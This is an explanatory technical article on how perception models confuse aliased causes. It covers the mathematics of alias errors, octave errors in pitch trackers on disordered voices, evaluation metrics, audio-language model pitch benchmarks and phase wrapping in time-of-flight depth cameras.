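# How perception models assign signals to the wrong source when inputs are aliased or ambiguous

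## What an alias is and when it outscores the right answer

A perception model is a program that infers what in the world produced a sensor's output. It might infer a pitch from a sound wave, a distance from reflected light, or a speaker's name from audio. Nearly all perception models now learn to do this from examples. They have difficulty with ambiguous inputs, which two or more causes explain about equally well. An alias is a wrong cause that would have produced the same or nearly the same input as the true one. If the model chooses the alias, it returns a misattribution, an output that names the wrong source, place or value. A misattribution usually looks as definite as a correct output.

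The term "aliasing" comes from signal processing, where it has a precise meaning and a known solution. In robotics, "perceptual aliasing" means that a sensor cannot tell different places or objects apart.

### A wave sampled too slowly

Suppose a recorder measures the height of a wave 8 times a second. A wave of 1 cycle per second (1 hertz) advances one eighth of a cycle between readings, while a 9 hertz wave advances one whole cycle plus one eighth. A whole cycle brings a wave back to the same height, so the two waves give identical readings for as long as the recorder runs. Waves of 17 hertz, 25 hertz and so on, in steps of the sampling rate, also give the same readings, so nobody can tell from the readings alone which wave was recorded.

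According to the sampling theorem, aliasing cannot happen if the recorder takes readings at more than twice the highest frequency present. Half the sampling rate is called the Nyquist frequency, after the engineer Harry Nyquist. It is 4 hertz in the example and 22,050 hertz for a compact disc, which stores 44,100 readings a second. Engineers therefore filter out frequencies above the Nyquist frequency before they sample. Filtering afterwards doesn't work, because the readings from the 9-hertz wave are identical to those from a 1-hertz wave.

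Prior knowledge can resolve the ambiguity by ruling out other candidates. If an engineer knows beforehand that the wave lies between 8 and 12 hertz, the same readings can only mean 9 hertz. Some radio receivers sample "too slowly" on purpose for this reason. A depth camera that measures a light wave by its position within one cycle cannot determine how many whole cycles have passed (phase wrapping), so it also needs outside knowledge to recover them.

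### Causes, measurements and scores

If s is the true cause and h(s) is the measurement it would produce without noise, the sensor delivers z = h(s) + noise. The model scores each candidate cause and outputs the one with the highest score. An alias a is exact if h(a) = h(s), and near if h(a) is so close to h(s) that noise can hide the difference.

Pathak, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space Planning*, formally define both notions for a robot that must work out which scene it is looking at. The noiseless measurement h(x, A) depends on the robot's viewpoint x and the scene A. Two scenes A₁ and A₂ are exactly aliased if there are viewpoints x and x′ for which h(x, A₁) = h(x′, A₂). The viewpoints may differ. For example, a corridor seen from one end can look like another corridor seen from the middle. Under the looser, probabilistic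 definition, the two scenes need only make an observation z almost equally likely, so that |P(z | A₁, x) − P(z | A₂, x′)| < ε for some small ε. (The printed formula has the same scene in both terms, which must be a slip.) Two scenes that both make z very unlikely also pass this test, so it is best applied only to observations that at least one of the scenes could plausibly produce.

In the same work, Pathak and colleagues simulated a robot in a four-floor building whose corridors differed only in which shelves were present. A conventional planner, which assumes the robot has correctly identified what it is looking at, matched the robot's view to the wrong corridor. Their method keeps several weighted candidates until later observations distinguish between them.

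Mathematicians treat this as an inverse problem, which means recovering a cause from an incomplete or noisy measurement of it. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that restore images and proves a counterpart to the near alias when noise has a fixed upper limit. If a network's output agrees with its input to within that limit, any false detail it adds can change the noiseless measurement by at most twice the limit, so the detail is nearly invisible to the sensor.

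### The chance that the alias wins

How often a near alias beats the true cause follows from detection theory, which communications engineers use for receivers that must decide whether a noisy voltage stands for a 0 or a 1. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *Hypothesis Testing*, set the problem up as one noise curve centred on two different values, and look for the choice with the smallest probability of error. That choice is the candidate with the highest probability given the measurement. It depends on how well the candidate fits and on how likely it was before the measurement arrived, its prior, which a learned model takes from how often the candidate occurred in training. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, in logarithms,

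score(c) = ln p(c) − |z − h(c)|² / 2σ²

where p(c) is the prior of candidate c.

Let d be the distance between h(s) and h(a). Only the noise along the line joining them matters, because noise at right angles to that line adds the same amount to both squared distances. Call the noise along the line t, counted from h(s) towards h(a). The true cause then misses the measurement by t and the alias misses it by d − t. Put the alias's score above the true cause's, cancel the t² terms, and the condition for an error is

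t > d/2 + (σ²/d) · ln( p(s)/p(a) )

With equal priors the logarithm vanishes, and the alias wins whenever noise carries the measurement past the halfway point. Unequal priors shift the boundary toward the less likely candidate, a point that TU Berlin's *Hypothesis Testing and MAP/ML Detection* makes for detectors in general. Dividing by σ turns t into a standard normal variable, so

P(alias wins) = Q( d/2σ + (σ/d) · ln( p(s)/p(a) ) )

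where Q(x) is the area under the standard normal curve above x. For equal priors this reduces to Q(d/2σ), which lecture notes from Mustansiriyah University (2024) derive for two voltage levels.

When two candidates lie d = 2σ apart and have equal priors, the alias outscores the right answer with probability Q(1), or 16%. If the alias was nine times as common in training, the second term is −1.10 and the probability rises to Q(−0.10), or 54%. The model then gets this cause wrong more often than right, even though the sensor and noise are the same. The table applies the formula to other distances.

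| Distance between the noiseless measurements | Equal priors | Alias nine times as common | Alias nine times as rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 31% | 96% | 0.35% |
| 2σ | 16% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 4σ | 2.3% | 7.3% | 0.54% |
| 6σ | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

As d approaches zero, the prior term outweighs the other term, and for an exact alias the more common candidate always scores higher. Pathak and colleagues reached this limit in a toy example with three objects. Once all three were identical, the weights on the candidates reflected only the prior.

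The rule that gives 54% is to choose the most probable candidate. Gallager (2006), in *Principles of Digital Communications I*, shows that this rule maximizes the chance of a correct decision averaged over all measurements. If the alias is also nine times as common in use, the rule errs on 7% of all inputs at d = 2σ, while a rule that ignored priors would err on 16%. But the rare cause, which produces a tenth of the inputs, accounts for about three quarters of the errors made by choosing the most probable candidate, and a single accuracy figure hides this. The rule can also do worse than ignoring priors when the causes are not as common in use as they were in the training set. If both causes are equally common in use, it errs on 28% of inputs.

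This analysis is idealized. A trained network only approximates these scores, real noise is often neither Gaussian nor independent, and several aliases may compete at once, which raises the chance that one of them outscores the right answer. The formula is most useful for identifying two quantities to check, the separation of the candidates in units of noise and the ratio of their priors.

### Why repetition does not help

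Ordinary measurement noise scatters estimates around the true value, so averaging the estimates reduces it. But the size of an alias error depends on how the sensor works. An octave error in a pitch tracker, for example, is 1,200 cents (hundredths of a semitone) at any pitch, as Aalto University's *Fundamental frequency (F0)* notes. The priors determine the direction of the error, so most errors replace a rare candidate with a common one. An engineer can therefore often predict what the wrong answer will be.

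Taking more readings may even raise the error rate. In the 54% case, if the model takes nine independent readings, decides on each, and goes with the majority, it is wrong about 60% of the time, and more readings push that figure up. Averaging the nine raw readings before making a single decision cuts the noise to a third, so d becomes six times the new σ and the error rate falls to 0.4%. This works only if the noise varies from reading to reading and the alias is a near one. With an exact alias, the average of a thousand readings still fits a as well as it fits s.

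### Averaging the candidates or picking one

The formula applies to models that score candidates and pick the one with the highest score. Many perception models instead output a single number, and designers usually train them to minimize squared error.

An answer that is never correct can have a lower average squared error than one that is correct half the time. Suppose an input fits an object at 2.0 m and an object at 3.5 m, and each was the truth in half of the training examples. The mean, 2.75 m, has the smallest average squared error, although there is no object there. It is always off by 0.75 m, so its root-mean-square (RMS) error is 0.75 m. A model that always answered 2.0 m would be exactly right half the time and off by 1.5 m otherwise, for an RMS error of 1.06 m.

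*Probabilistic Discriminative Models Address the Tactile Perceptual Aliasing Problem* (Lloyd, Lin and Lepora, 2021) points out that ordinary regression assumes an invertible sensor, meaning each reading has a single cause, and that touch sensors break this assumption. On test data that included ambiguous contacts, the paper's squared-error network located the contact with an RMS error of 3.5 mm, while a network that represented several possible answers and reported the highest peak had an error of 5.1 mm. With the ambiguous contacts removed, the errors were 0.54 mm and 0.45 mm respectively, so the peak-picking network was more accurate when there was only one answer.

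A classification network handles an ambiguous input by choosing the most likely answer. The designer divides the range of distances into cells, and the network learns a score for each cell that approaches the share of similar training examples in which that cell was correct. If the true distance was 2.0 m in 55% of the examples that look like this input and 3.5 m in 45%, the network outputs 2.0 m, which is right 55% of the time and off by 1.5 m otherwise. Whether it is better to choose one distance or average them depends on the use. A robot arm that reaches for the mean, which lies between the two distances, misses the object every time, but the mean may be good enough for a rough estimate of average distance.

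A better design cannot resolve this dilemma if the measurement is the only input. Iagaru and colleagues build on a theorem that any method's worst-case error is at least half the largest distance between two causes that share a measurement. In the example, this minimum is 0.75 m, and the useless answer of 2.75 m attains it exactly. In *Average Kernel Sizes*, Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2025) prove that the average error is at least half the average distance between causes that share a measurement. This bound applies to any method, including neural networks, and an engineer who can sample such causes can compute it before training.

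### The margin as a warning sign

When a model scores every candidate, it takes almost no extra computation to find the margin, which is the difference in score between the best candidate and the next distinct one. A small margin is a warning sign. To measure it, the program has to skip the cells next to the best one and look for the next separate peak, because a neighbouring cell, such as 2.01 m beside 2.00 m, usually scores nearly as well and is practically the same answer.

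With two candidates and the logarithmic scores above, a margin of m corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) that the winner is right. A margin of 0.1 gives 52%, and a margin of 2.2 gives 90%. Margins can be thin even when the right candidate wins. In a demonstration by Aalto University on an easy recording, a correlation method found the right pitch for all five tones, but for the lowest and highest tones other peaks were almost as high as the true one. Pathak and colleagues use a related quantity in planning. They penalize actions that would leave the weights on the robot's candidates nearly equal, so the robot tends to move to where the candidates look different.

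The margin can mislead when it comes from the prior rather than the input. If an exact alias was nine times as common in training as the true cause, the alias leads by ln 9, or about 2.2, on every such input, and the model gives it a probability of 90%. That probability is accurate on average over the training set, but it doesn't help identify the cases where the rarer cause is present. A small margin is therefore worth acting on, but a large one is weak evidence that the answer is right unless the priors in use match those in training. A regression network that outputs a single number has no margin to check.

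### Missing, ignored or planted

An alias can outscore the right answer because the input lacks the information needed to tell them apart, because the model doesn't use that information when it is present, or because someone planted the alias. The remedies have little in common, so it helps to know which cause applies.

The readings from the undersampled wave lack the information to separate 9 hertz from 1 hertz, so better training can only match the model's prior to the world. Iagaru and colleagues prove a similar limit for image restoration. Any method whose outputs agree with the input and which commits to a narrow range of answers will invent false details of sizes up to about half the spread of the causes that fit the input. Avoiding this requires a better sensor, a second measurement, firmer knowledge of what can occur, or a model that doesn't commit to a narrow range of answers.

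Ignored information is harder to recognize, since the output looks the same. Iagaru and colleagues trained a network to restore 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits from blurred 12 by 12 versions, and withheld every 1, 3 and 4 from the training set. No two digits in the data have exactly the same small version, so each clean input has only one possible original. When trained without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the withheld digits. When trained with noise, it turned a 4 into a 9, and kept producing the 9 when the input had fresh noise. Over 51 inputs, every output stayed within 0.70 of the 9 and at least 0.90 away from the 4, measured as the average difference per pixel where the two digits differ.

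Whether this counts as ignoring information depends partly on the noise one expects. The stronger training noise had a size of 0.6, while the closest small images in the data are 0.2 to 0.4 apart. A system facing such noise could not rely on fine differences, and with no 4s in its training set, it had little reason to propose one. But the clean input did contain the difference, and the other network used it. This suggests trying a second method on the same input as a practical test. If any such method recovers the true cause, the information was present and retraining might work.

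A planted alias can be small. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) examines networks that reconstruct medical images from incomplete measurements, and shows that a deliberately designed disturbance, too faint to see, makes one such network draw structures that the original image does not contain. The paper's explanation is close to the definition of a near alias. If a network has learned to return two quite different images for two almost equal measurements, its output must change steeply somewhere between them, so a small change in the measurements is enough to switch the output from one image to the other.

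The error formula shows how small a disturbance an attacker needs. At d = 2σ with equal priors, moving the measurement by just over one σ in the right direction is enough. Random noise in a measurement of 10,000 numbers has a typical total length of 100σ, but it spreads over all directions, so usually little of it falls in that one. A planted disturbance can therefore be about a hundred times smaller than the noise the system routinely handles. Random noise also sometimes falls in the right direction by chance. Gottschling and colleagues report a false dark area in a reconstruction when they used the worst of 100 random noise patterns, and again with the worst of 20 and with a single draw, so a false detail of this kind doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

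## Pitch trackers that report the wrong octave

When someone holds a vowel, their vocal folds open and close at a nearly steady rate, releasing a puff of air each time. If this happens 200 times a second, the sound wave repeats every 5 milliseconds and has a fundamental frequency of 200 Hz, which listeners hear as its pitch. The wave also contains harmonics, which are tones at whole multiples of the fundamental (400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on). A pitch tracker is a program that estimates the fundamental frequency from a recording, usually every few milliseconds. Pitch trackers are used in speech synthesis, music transcription and voice clinics.

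### Why half the frequency fits

A 200 Hz wave repeats every 5 ms, so it also repeats every 10 ms. Ten milliseconds is the period of 100 Hz, one octave lower, which makes 100 Hz an alias of 200 Hz. The harmonics at 200, 400 and 600 Hz fit both pitches, because they are all multiples of 100 as well as 200. The only evidence against 100 Hz is the absence of tones at 100, 300 and 500 Hz. A candidate an octave too high, at 400 Hz, fits less well because it cannot account for the tones at 200 and 600 Hz.

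Many trackers use autocorrelation, which compares the wave with a delayed copy of itself and scores each delay by how well the two match. For a perfectly regular voice that repeats every 5 ms, delays of 5 ms and 10 ms both score 1, the maximum. The tracker needs a rule to break the tie, and a little noise can make either delay score higher.

If every second cycle is made 20% weaker, the strengths run 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8. This wave is the sum of a regular wave of strength 0.9 and a small wave of strength 0.1 that flips sign every 5 ms. The small wave repeats only every 10 ms, and its second half is its first half upside down, so it contains only odd multiples of 100 Hz. It therefore adds tones at 100, 300 and 500 Hz, which voice scientists call subharmonics, each about one ninth as strong as the harmonics beside it.

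The signal now contains evidence for 100 Hz, which breaks the tie. If each cycle dies away before the next begins, a delay of 5 ms lines up strong cycles with weak ones and scores 2 × 1 × 0.8 / (1² + 0.8²) = 0.976. A delay of 10 ms lines up each cycle with one of equal strength and still scores 1, so a tracker that takes the higher peak reports 100 Hz by a margin of 0.024. If the weak cycles are half as strong as the others, the 5 ms score drops to 0.80 and the margin grows to 0.20.

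### From a waveform to one number

Neural pitch trackers replace the autocorrelation score with a learned one. *Cross-domain Neural Pitch and Periodicity Estimation* (Morrison, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes the best known of them, CREPE. CREPE takes 64 ms of sound, or 1,024 readings at 16,000 a second, and rescales the readings to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Six layers of learned filters process them, and a final layer produces 360 scores, one for each pitch bin. The bins are 20 cents apart and run from about 32 Hz to about 2,000 Hz.

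CREPE gives each pitch bin a separate score between 0 and 1, so 100 Hz and 200 Hz can both score highly. To get a single pitch, the program finds the highest-scoring bin and takes a weighted average over a window of nine bins around it. An octave spans 60 bins, so the average never blends two octaves.

FCN-F0 is a faster descendant of CREPE with 486 pitch bins, spaced 12.5 cents apart between 30 and 1,000 Hz. The version that voice researchers have tested most closely uses a window of 993 samples at 8 kHz, or 124 ms. That is about 25 cycles of a 200 Hz voice, twice as many as CREPE's window holds.

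### Trackers on disordered voices

Subharmonics are rare in healthy speech but common in disordered voices, where the vocal folds may alternate between strong and weak cycles or the left and right folds may vibrate at different rates. Ikuma, Kunduk and McWhorter (2025), in *Comparison of fundamental frequency estimators with subharmonic voice signals*, tested five trackers on 710 recordings of a sustained "ah", 53 from people with normal voices and 657 from people with disordered ones. They cut the recordings into 50 ms intervals and dropped those without a pitch, which left 15,941 intervals.

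The database came without pitch labels, so the researchers made their own. They started with estimates from Praat, a widely used phonetics program, corrected them by listening and by inspecting a spectrogram, and refined them by fitting a model of the harmonics. Where strong subharmonics lasted through a recording, they considered the speaker's sex, since a lowest tone under 100 Hz in a woman's voice is probably a subharmonic, and then looked for the individual cycles in the waveform.

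Praat finds candidate pitches by autocorrelation, then chooses the most plausible path through them over time, with a penalty for jumps. YAAPT combines evidence from the waveform and the spectrum before a similar path search. Harvest passes the sound through a bank of filters, each of which produces a candidate, then chooses among them with a set of rules. The other two of the five trackers were CREPE and FCN-F0. As a baseline, the team also ran Praat without its path search, leaving plain autocorrelation.

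To classify each pitch estimate, Ikuma and colleagues summed the spectral power at f, 2f, 3f and so on for every possible fundamental f. The resulting curve has peaks near the true frequency and near one half, one third and one quarter of it. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the peak at the labelled frequency, as a subharmonic error if it fell on a peak at a lower frequency, and as another kind of error otherwise.

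They also measured the strength of the subharmonics relative to the regular harmonics. The last column of the table covers the 755 intervals in which autocorrelation made a subharmonic error and this ratio exceeded −10 decibels. The ratio is roughly −10 decibels when cycles alternate 10% above and below their average, as in the worked example. Earlier listening tests put the lower limit of an audible effect at that level.

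| Tracker | Correct, all intervals | Subharmonic errors | Correct, strong subharmonics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation only | 62% | 35.4% | none, by selection |
| Praat | 88% | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| YAAPT | 88% | 1.6% | 46.0% |
| Harvest | 95% | about 1% | 54.3% |
| CREPE | 95% | about 3% | 53.4% |
| FCN-F0 | 96% | 2.0% | 63.7% |

The errors of plain autocorrelation fell into two groups. Most occurred where subharmonics were very weak, around −25 decibels. Ikuma and colleagues think these voices were essentially regular and the errors happened by chance, because 5 ms and 10 ms were nearly tied. All five trackers corrected most of these errors. The smaller group, around −10 decibels, probably contained real subharmonics, and Praat failed on almost all of it. None of the trackers was reliable once the ratio exceeded −3 decibels.

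YAAPT had a low rate of subharmonic errors, but it made other errors in 11% of intervals, often by reporting 150 Hz regardless of the voice or by doubling the true frequency.

Neither network was trained on disordered voices. CREPE was trained on synthesized music and FCN-F0 on healthy English and French speech. Ikuma and colleagues suggest that the networks use cues besides periodicity, such as the relative strengths and phases of the harmonics, but did not test this.

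The exact error rates depend on how close the ratio of true to estimated frequency must be to a whole number. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Pitch Estimation Algorithms* (Ikuma, McWhorter and Kunduk, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same database, required it to be within 0.01. By that rule, CREPE made subharmonic errors in 2.0% of frames and FCN-F0 in 1.4%. The direction of the errors depends less on the threshold. CREPE reported a fraction of the true frequency in 316 frames and double the true frequency in only 17.

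### How a wrong octave hides a disorder

Clinicians judge a voice partly by its shimmer, the average difference in strength between neighbouring cycles divided by their mean strength. When cycles alternate between strengths of 1 and 0.8, shimmer is 0.2/0.9, or 22%. If the tracker reports 100 Hz, the software treats each pair of strong and weak cycles as one cycle. Every pair is identical to the next, so the software calculates a shimmer of zero.

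The harmonics-to-noise ratio fails in the same way. If the tracker reports 200 Hz, the tones at 100, 300 and 500 Hz count as noise, but if it reports 100 Hz, they count as harmonics, so a rough voice can score in the normal range. Ikuma and colleagues therefore consider a wrong octave worse than no answer, which only leaves the measurement blank.

Some of the study's labels may be wrong, because they are human judgments that began as Praat estimates, and a woman's voice with strong subharmonics can pass for an ordinary man's. The study also used sustained vowels, which are steadier than conversation, so its results may not hold for running speech. An earlier comparison on running speech, which Ikuma and colleagues discuss, found that Harvest's predecessor made fewer halving errors than FCN-F0 in patients with head and neck cancer.

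### Whether the lower answer is wrong

In *Voting-Based Pitch Estimation with Temporal and Frequential Alignment and Correlation Aware Selection*, Koguchi and Koriyama (2026) define the fundamental frequency as the reciprocal of the signal's shortest period. By that definition, the voice with alternating cycles has a fundamental of 100 Hz, because it does not repeat exactly after 5 ms. Ikuma and colleagues acknowledge that the lower answer is not technically an error when subharmonics are really present, but they consider it undesirable for clinical use.

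A clinician wants the rate at which the vocal folds open and close, which is 200 Hz. An audio editor who wants to loop a short piece of the same recording needs the full 10 ms period, because a shorter loop would lose the alternation between cycles. When the two folds vibrate at different rates, there may be no single correct frequency to report. If the left fold vibrates at 200 Hz and the right at 150 Hz, the sound repeats every 20 ms, so its mathematical fundamental is 50 Hz, even though neither fold vibrates at that rate.

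This objection doesn't apply to the accidental errors, where the voice repeats after 5 ms but the tracker reports 100 Hz. And once a tracker has a purpose, the choice of definition is not arbitrary. An autocorrelation tracker uses the mathematical definition by design, whereas a neural tracker learns whichever definition its training labels follow.

### Scores that hide the octave

Researchers measure pitch errors in cents, as 1200 × log₂(estimate/truth). Raw pitch accuracy is the share of voiced frames in which the error is smaller than 50 cents. Raw chroma accuracy first removes whole octaves from the error, so it accepts any C for a C, in whatever octave, and a 200 Hz voice reported as 100 Hz scores as a hit. Morrison and colleagues use the gap between the two figures as a sign of halving and doubling errors. (Taken literally, their printed formula accepts an error of 1,210 cents but not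 one of 1,190. It should measure the distance to the nearest octave.)

On a mixture of speech and music, a retrained CREPE scored 97.5% and 97.8%, a gap of 0.3 percentage points. pYIN, a signal-processing tracker, scored 84.8% and 86.4%, a gap of 1.7 points.

Nieradzik (2025) includes a separate penalty for octave errors in the evaluation of *SwiftF0*, a small neural pitch tracker with 95,842 parameters, compared with CREPE's 22 million. The measure, octave accuracy, is exp(−10 × the share of frames with an octave error). Octave errors in 1% of frames lower it to 90%, and errors in 10% of frames lower it to 37%. The table shows raw pitch, raw chroma and octave accuracy, in that order, averaged over three datasets. In the noisy condition, the signal was ten times as powerful as the noise.

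| Tracker | Clean sound (pitch / chroma / octave) | Noisy sound (pitch / chroma / octave) |
|---|---|---|
| SwiftF0 | 90.1 / 90.1 / 96.8 | 89.9 / 90.2 / 93.5 |
| CREPE | 70.9 / 71.0 / 92.6 | 72.3 / 72.4 / 91.7 |
| PENN (Morrison and colleagues' tracker) | 85.4 / 86.2 / 86.7 | 72.2 / 73.9 / 41.0 |
| Praat | 89.2 / 90.3 / 84.4 | 83.6 / 86.7 / 56.6 |
| YAAPT | 82.7 / 86.3 / 59.9 | 77.3 / 85.0 / 36.5 |

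On clean sound, Praat has higher chroma accuracy than SwiftF0 but lower pitch accuracy. Chroma accuracy ignores octave errors, so a benchmark that reported only chroma would rank Praat above SwiftF0, which is the wrong order for anyone who needs the correct octave.

Octave accuracy is also flawed on its own and is most useful alongside the gap between chroma accuracy and pitch accuracy. It counts any estimate that is off by more than 40% as an octave error, including a note a musical fifth too high, which is off by 50%. In noise, PENN's octave accuracy of 41.0% implies errors of this size in at least 8.9% of frames, but its chroma accuracy exceeds its pitch accuracy by only 1.7 points, so most of them were probably not octave errors. YAAPT's similar octave accuracy implies such errors in at least 10.1% of frames, and its gap of 7.7 points suggests that most of them were octave errors.

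SwiftF0's lead in noise calls for some caution because Nieradzik was evaluating his own model, and he took the test noise from the same collection of household recordings that supplied noise for its training.

The scores over pitch bins could also show that the octave is in doubt, depending on how a program summarizes them. Suppose a tracker gives probabilities of one half each to 100 Hz and 200 Hz. SwiftF0's confidence is the total probability close to the winning bin, here 50%. Nieradzik uses a threshold of about 90%, so the program would discard the frame. Morrison and colleagues use entropy to measure how concentrated the probabilities are, and two equal peaks score 0.905 out of 1. They designed the measure to detect whether any pitch is present, so a high score is correct here, but it doesn't show that the octave is uncertain.

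### Changing the ear and the training sounds

Deep neural networks make octave errors too, as simpler trackers do. Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, trained 400 networks of different designs on 2.1 million 50 ms clips of speech and musical instruments mixed with background noise. The networks received the simulated firing of 100 auditory nerve fibres and assigned each clip to one of 700 frequency bins between 80 and 1,000 Hz. The median error was well below 1%. When the best network was wrong, its answer was nearly always a neighbouring bin or one a whole number of octaves away, as happens when people match pitches.

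The networks also shared an octave illusion with human listeners. Shifting the phases of every second harmonic doubles the number of peaks in a wave without changing its period. Listeners then report a pitch an octave higher, but only if the sound lacks its low-numbered harmonics. The ten best networks did the same, although their training had included no such sounds.

Saddler and colleagues then altered the simulated ear for some networks and the training sounds for others. The networks showed human-like pitch behaviour only when the ear preserved fine timing and the training sounds resembled natural ones. According to MIT's *Using deep neural networks to understand pitch perception*, when the researchers loosened the link between the timing of nerve signals and the sound's vibrations, the network's pitch judgments became less like those of people with normal hearing. *Questions and controversies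 surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch* connects the work to an older proposal that the statistics of everyday periodic sounds, such as voiced speech, explain many features of pitch perception.

These experiments measured similarity to human listeners rather than accuracy. To measure accuracy, Morrison and colleagues trained the same network design on music alone, on speech alone and on both together. The network trained on music alone did poorly on male speakers, perhaps because the music contained few notes in their range. Training on both raised accuracy on speech from 94.4% to 95.1% and lowered accuracy on music by less than 0.1 percentage points.

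### Summing harmonics, smoothing and voting

A tracker can check multiples of each candidate delay before selecting a pitch. In *Harmonic Summation-Based Robust Pitch Estimation in Noisy and Reverberant Environments*, Singh and Demuynck (2025) score each delay by how little the wave differs from its delayed copy, then add the scores at two, three and more times that delay. For a 200 Hz voice, the delays of 5, 10, 15 and 20 ms all match well. The candidate an octave too high, 2.5 ms, has a worse total because it scores poorly at 2.5 and 7.5 ms.

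The sum gives less protection against the lower octave, because delays of 10, 20, 30 and 40 ms also match well. It helps mainly when noise happens to strengthen one long delay, since the noise is unlikely to produce a match at every multiple of that delay. Singh and Demuynck found that low-frequency noise causes many halving errors for women's voices. PEFAC, a tracker that suppresses such noise, tended to double the pitch instead.

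Their method also adds up the scores of neighbouring frames and then searches for the best path through time. It makes a new estimate at every reading of the sound and allows only moves to an adjacent pitch, so the path cannot jump an octave from one estimate to the next.

Singh and Demuynck count an estimate as a gross error if it is off by more than 5%. Harmonic summation reduced the rate of gross errors by up to 13%, and summing neighbouring frames reduced it by a further 2% in the noisier conditions. With both echo and the noise level used for SwiftF0, their method made gross errors in 34% of voiced frames in one speech database, compared with 38% for YIN, the next best tracker. When the noise was as strong as the speech, PEFAC did slightly better than their method, with 55% against 57%. These figures include all gross errors, not only octave errors, and the comparison included no neural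 tracker.

Smoothing can also spread an error. Ikuma and colleagues found that Praat's path search introduced subharmonic errors in 1.6% of the intervals that plain autocorrelation had right. In those recordings, most intervals were estimated at the lower octave, so the smoothest path kept those wrong estimates and changed the correct ones to match.

Voting combines the pitch estimates of several trackers run on the same sound. Koguchi and Koriyama take the median of nine trackers, including CREPE and a version of FCN-F0. If five report 200 Hz and four report 100 Hz, the median is 200 Hz, whereas the mean would be 156 Hz. Before the vote, their program shifts each tracker's output in time and frequency to remove constant offsets.

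The benefit depends on how often the trackers err together. Koguchi and Koriyama show that the variance of the median is roughly proportional to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where n is the number of trackers and ρ is the average correlation between the signs of their errors. Nine independent trackers would cut the variance to a ninth, but nine with a correlation of 0.5 would cut it only to five ninths. The derivation also assumes that each tracker is as likely to err upwards as downwards. Neither independence nor this symmetry fits voices with subharmonics well. In the 2024 analysis by Ikuma and colleagues, 78% of CREPE's subharmonic errors and 82% of FCN-F0's fell on frames where autocorrelation also made a subharmonic error, although autocorrelation made such errors in only 35% of all frames.

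On clean speech, singing and music, the vote was correct to within 25 cents in 66.9% of frames, compared with 64.2% for the best single tracker. That comparison leaves out REAPER, which was one of the nine voters and had also supplied the reference pitch for the speech. At a tolerance of 50 cents, the vote reached 76.8%, while SWIPE′, a tracker that matches the spectrum to a template, reached 80.9%. With noise as strong as the signal, the vote scored 42.3% and CREPE alone scored 50.7%.

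Ikuma and colleagues propose retraining the networks on voices with strong subharmonics, which they have not yet tried. They also suggest using high-speed video of the larynx or electrodes on the neck to establish the true rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Either method would observe the folds directly, so the octave would no longer have to be inferred from the period of the sound.

### Audio-language models

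An audio-language model answers questions about a recording in words. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on 28 tasks with synthesized notes, from naming a single tone to following one voice in a Bach chorale. It compared them with two specialized systems: a signal-processing program and Basic Pitch, a small neural network for transcribing music.

The specialized systems averaged 73.2% and 75.2%. The best model, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus, averaged 53.9%, and the two Gemini models and Audio Flamingo Next Instruct all scored below 20%. The models scored lower even though each could answer with a note name, a note number and a frequency, and on most of the pitch tasks only one of the three had to be right.

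On the twelve tasks that ask for one pitch, Liessens Dujardin and colleagues counted answers with the right note name in the wrong octave.

| Model | Exactly right | Right note, wrong octave |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus | 81.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen-3.5 Omni Flash | 63.3% | 2.9% |
| Audio Flamingo Next Instruct | 28.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 8.5% |

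A blind guess among the 61 notes of the basic task would have the right name but the wrong octave about 7% of the time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly exceeds that rate, so octave confusion explains a small part of the models' failures. Some of the other errors look like a default answer. Gemini 3 Flash answered A4, the note orchestras tune to, in about three quarters of its usable replies when asked for a note name or a frequency.

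Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to detect more about pitch than its open answers show. It named 7.1% of the notes correctly on 42 recordings, but averaged 58.7% when given five options, where guessing would give about 20%. Its accuracy was 66.7% when the options were two semitones apart and 52.4% when they were six apart. At six semitones, one of the wrong options is always exactly an octave from the right one, which could explain the drop, though two of the other models did better at the wider spacing. Playing a named reference tone before the note raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 13.8% to 58.5% on matched notes, but lowered Audio Flamingo Next Instruct's from 36.2% to 13.8%.

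## Depth cameras that are wrong by a whole wavelength

An indirect time-of-flight camera lights the scene with infrared light whose brightness rises and falls many millions of times a second. For each pixel, it calculates the distance to the surface from how far the returning light lags behind the outgoing light. Microsoft's Kinect One used this method, and makers of robots and augmented-reality headsets use it too. The camera can measure the lag only as a fraction of one cycle, so several distances fit each reading equally well. This ambiguity is called phase wrapping.

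### How phase becomes distance

Suppose the lamp brightens and dims 100 million times a second (100 megahertz, or MHz). Light travels 3 m during one cycle, so the peaks of brightness are 3 m apart. If a surface moves back by 1.5 m, the light's round trip grows by 3 m and the returning light arrives exactly one cycle later. For a surface at distance d, the lag in radians is

φ = 4πfd / c

where f is the modulation frequency and c is the speed of light.

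To measure this lag, or phase, each pixel takes several exposures during which its sensitivity also rises and falls at 100 MHz. *Deep End-to-End Time-of-Flight Imaging* (Su, Heide and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest version, which needs two exposures. When the sensitivity is in phase with the lamp, the reading is proportional to cos φ, and when it lags by a quarter of a cycle, the reading is proportional to sin φ. Together the two readings determine φ except for whole cycles, so a surface at 2.0 m, which delays the light by 480°, gives the same readings (−0.50 and 0.87) as a surface at 0.5 m, which delays it by 120°.

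The measurement leaves out whole cycles, and recovering them is called phase unwrapping. At modulation frequency f, the longest distance a camera can report without ambiguity is c/2f, which is 1.5 m at 100 MHz and 5 m at 30 MHz. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) shows with simulated cameras that anything further away appears closer than it is. The measured light path is then wrong by a whole wavelength, and the reported distance by half a wavelength.

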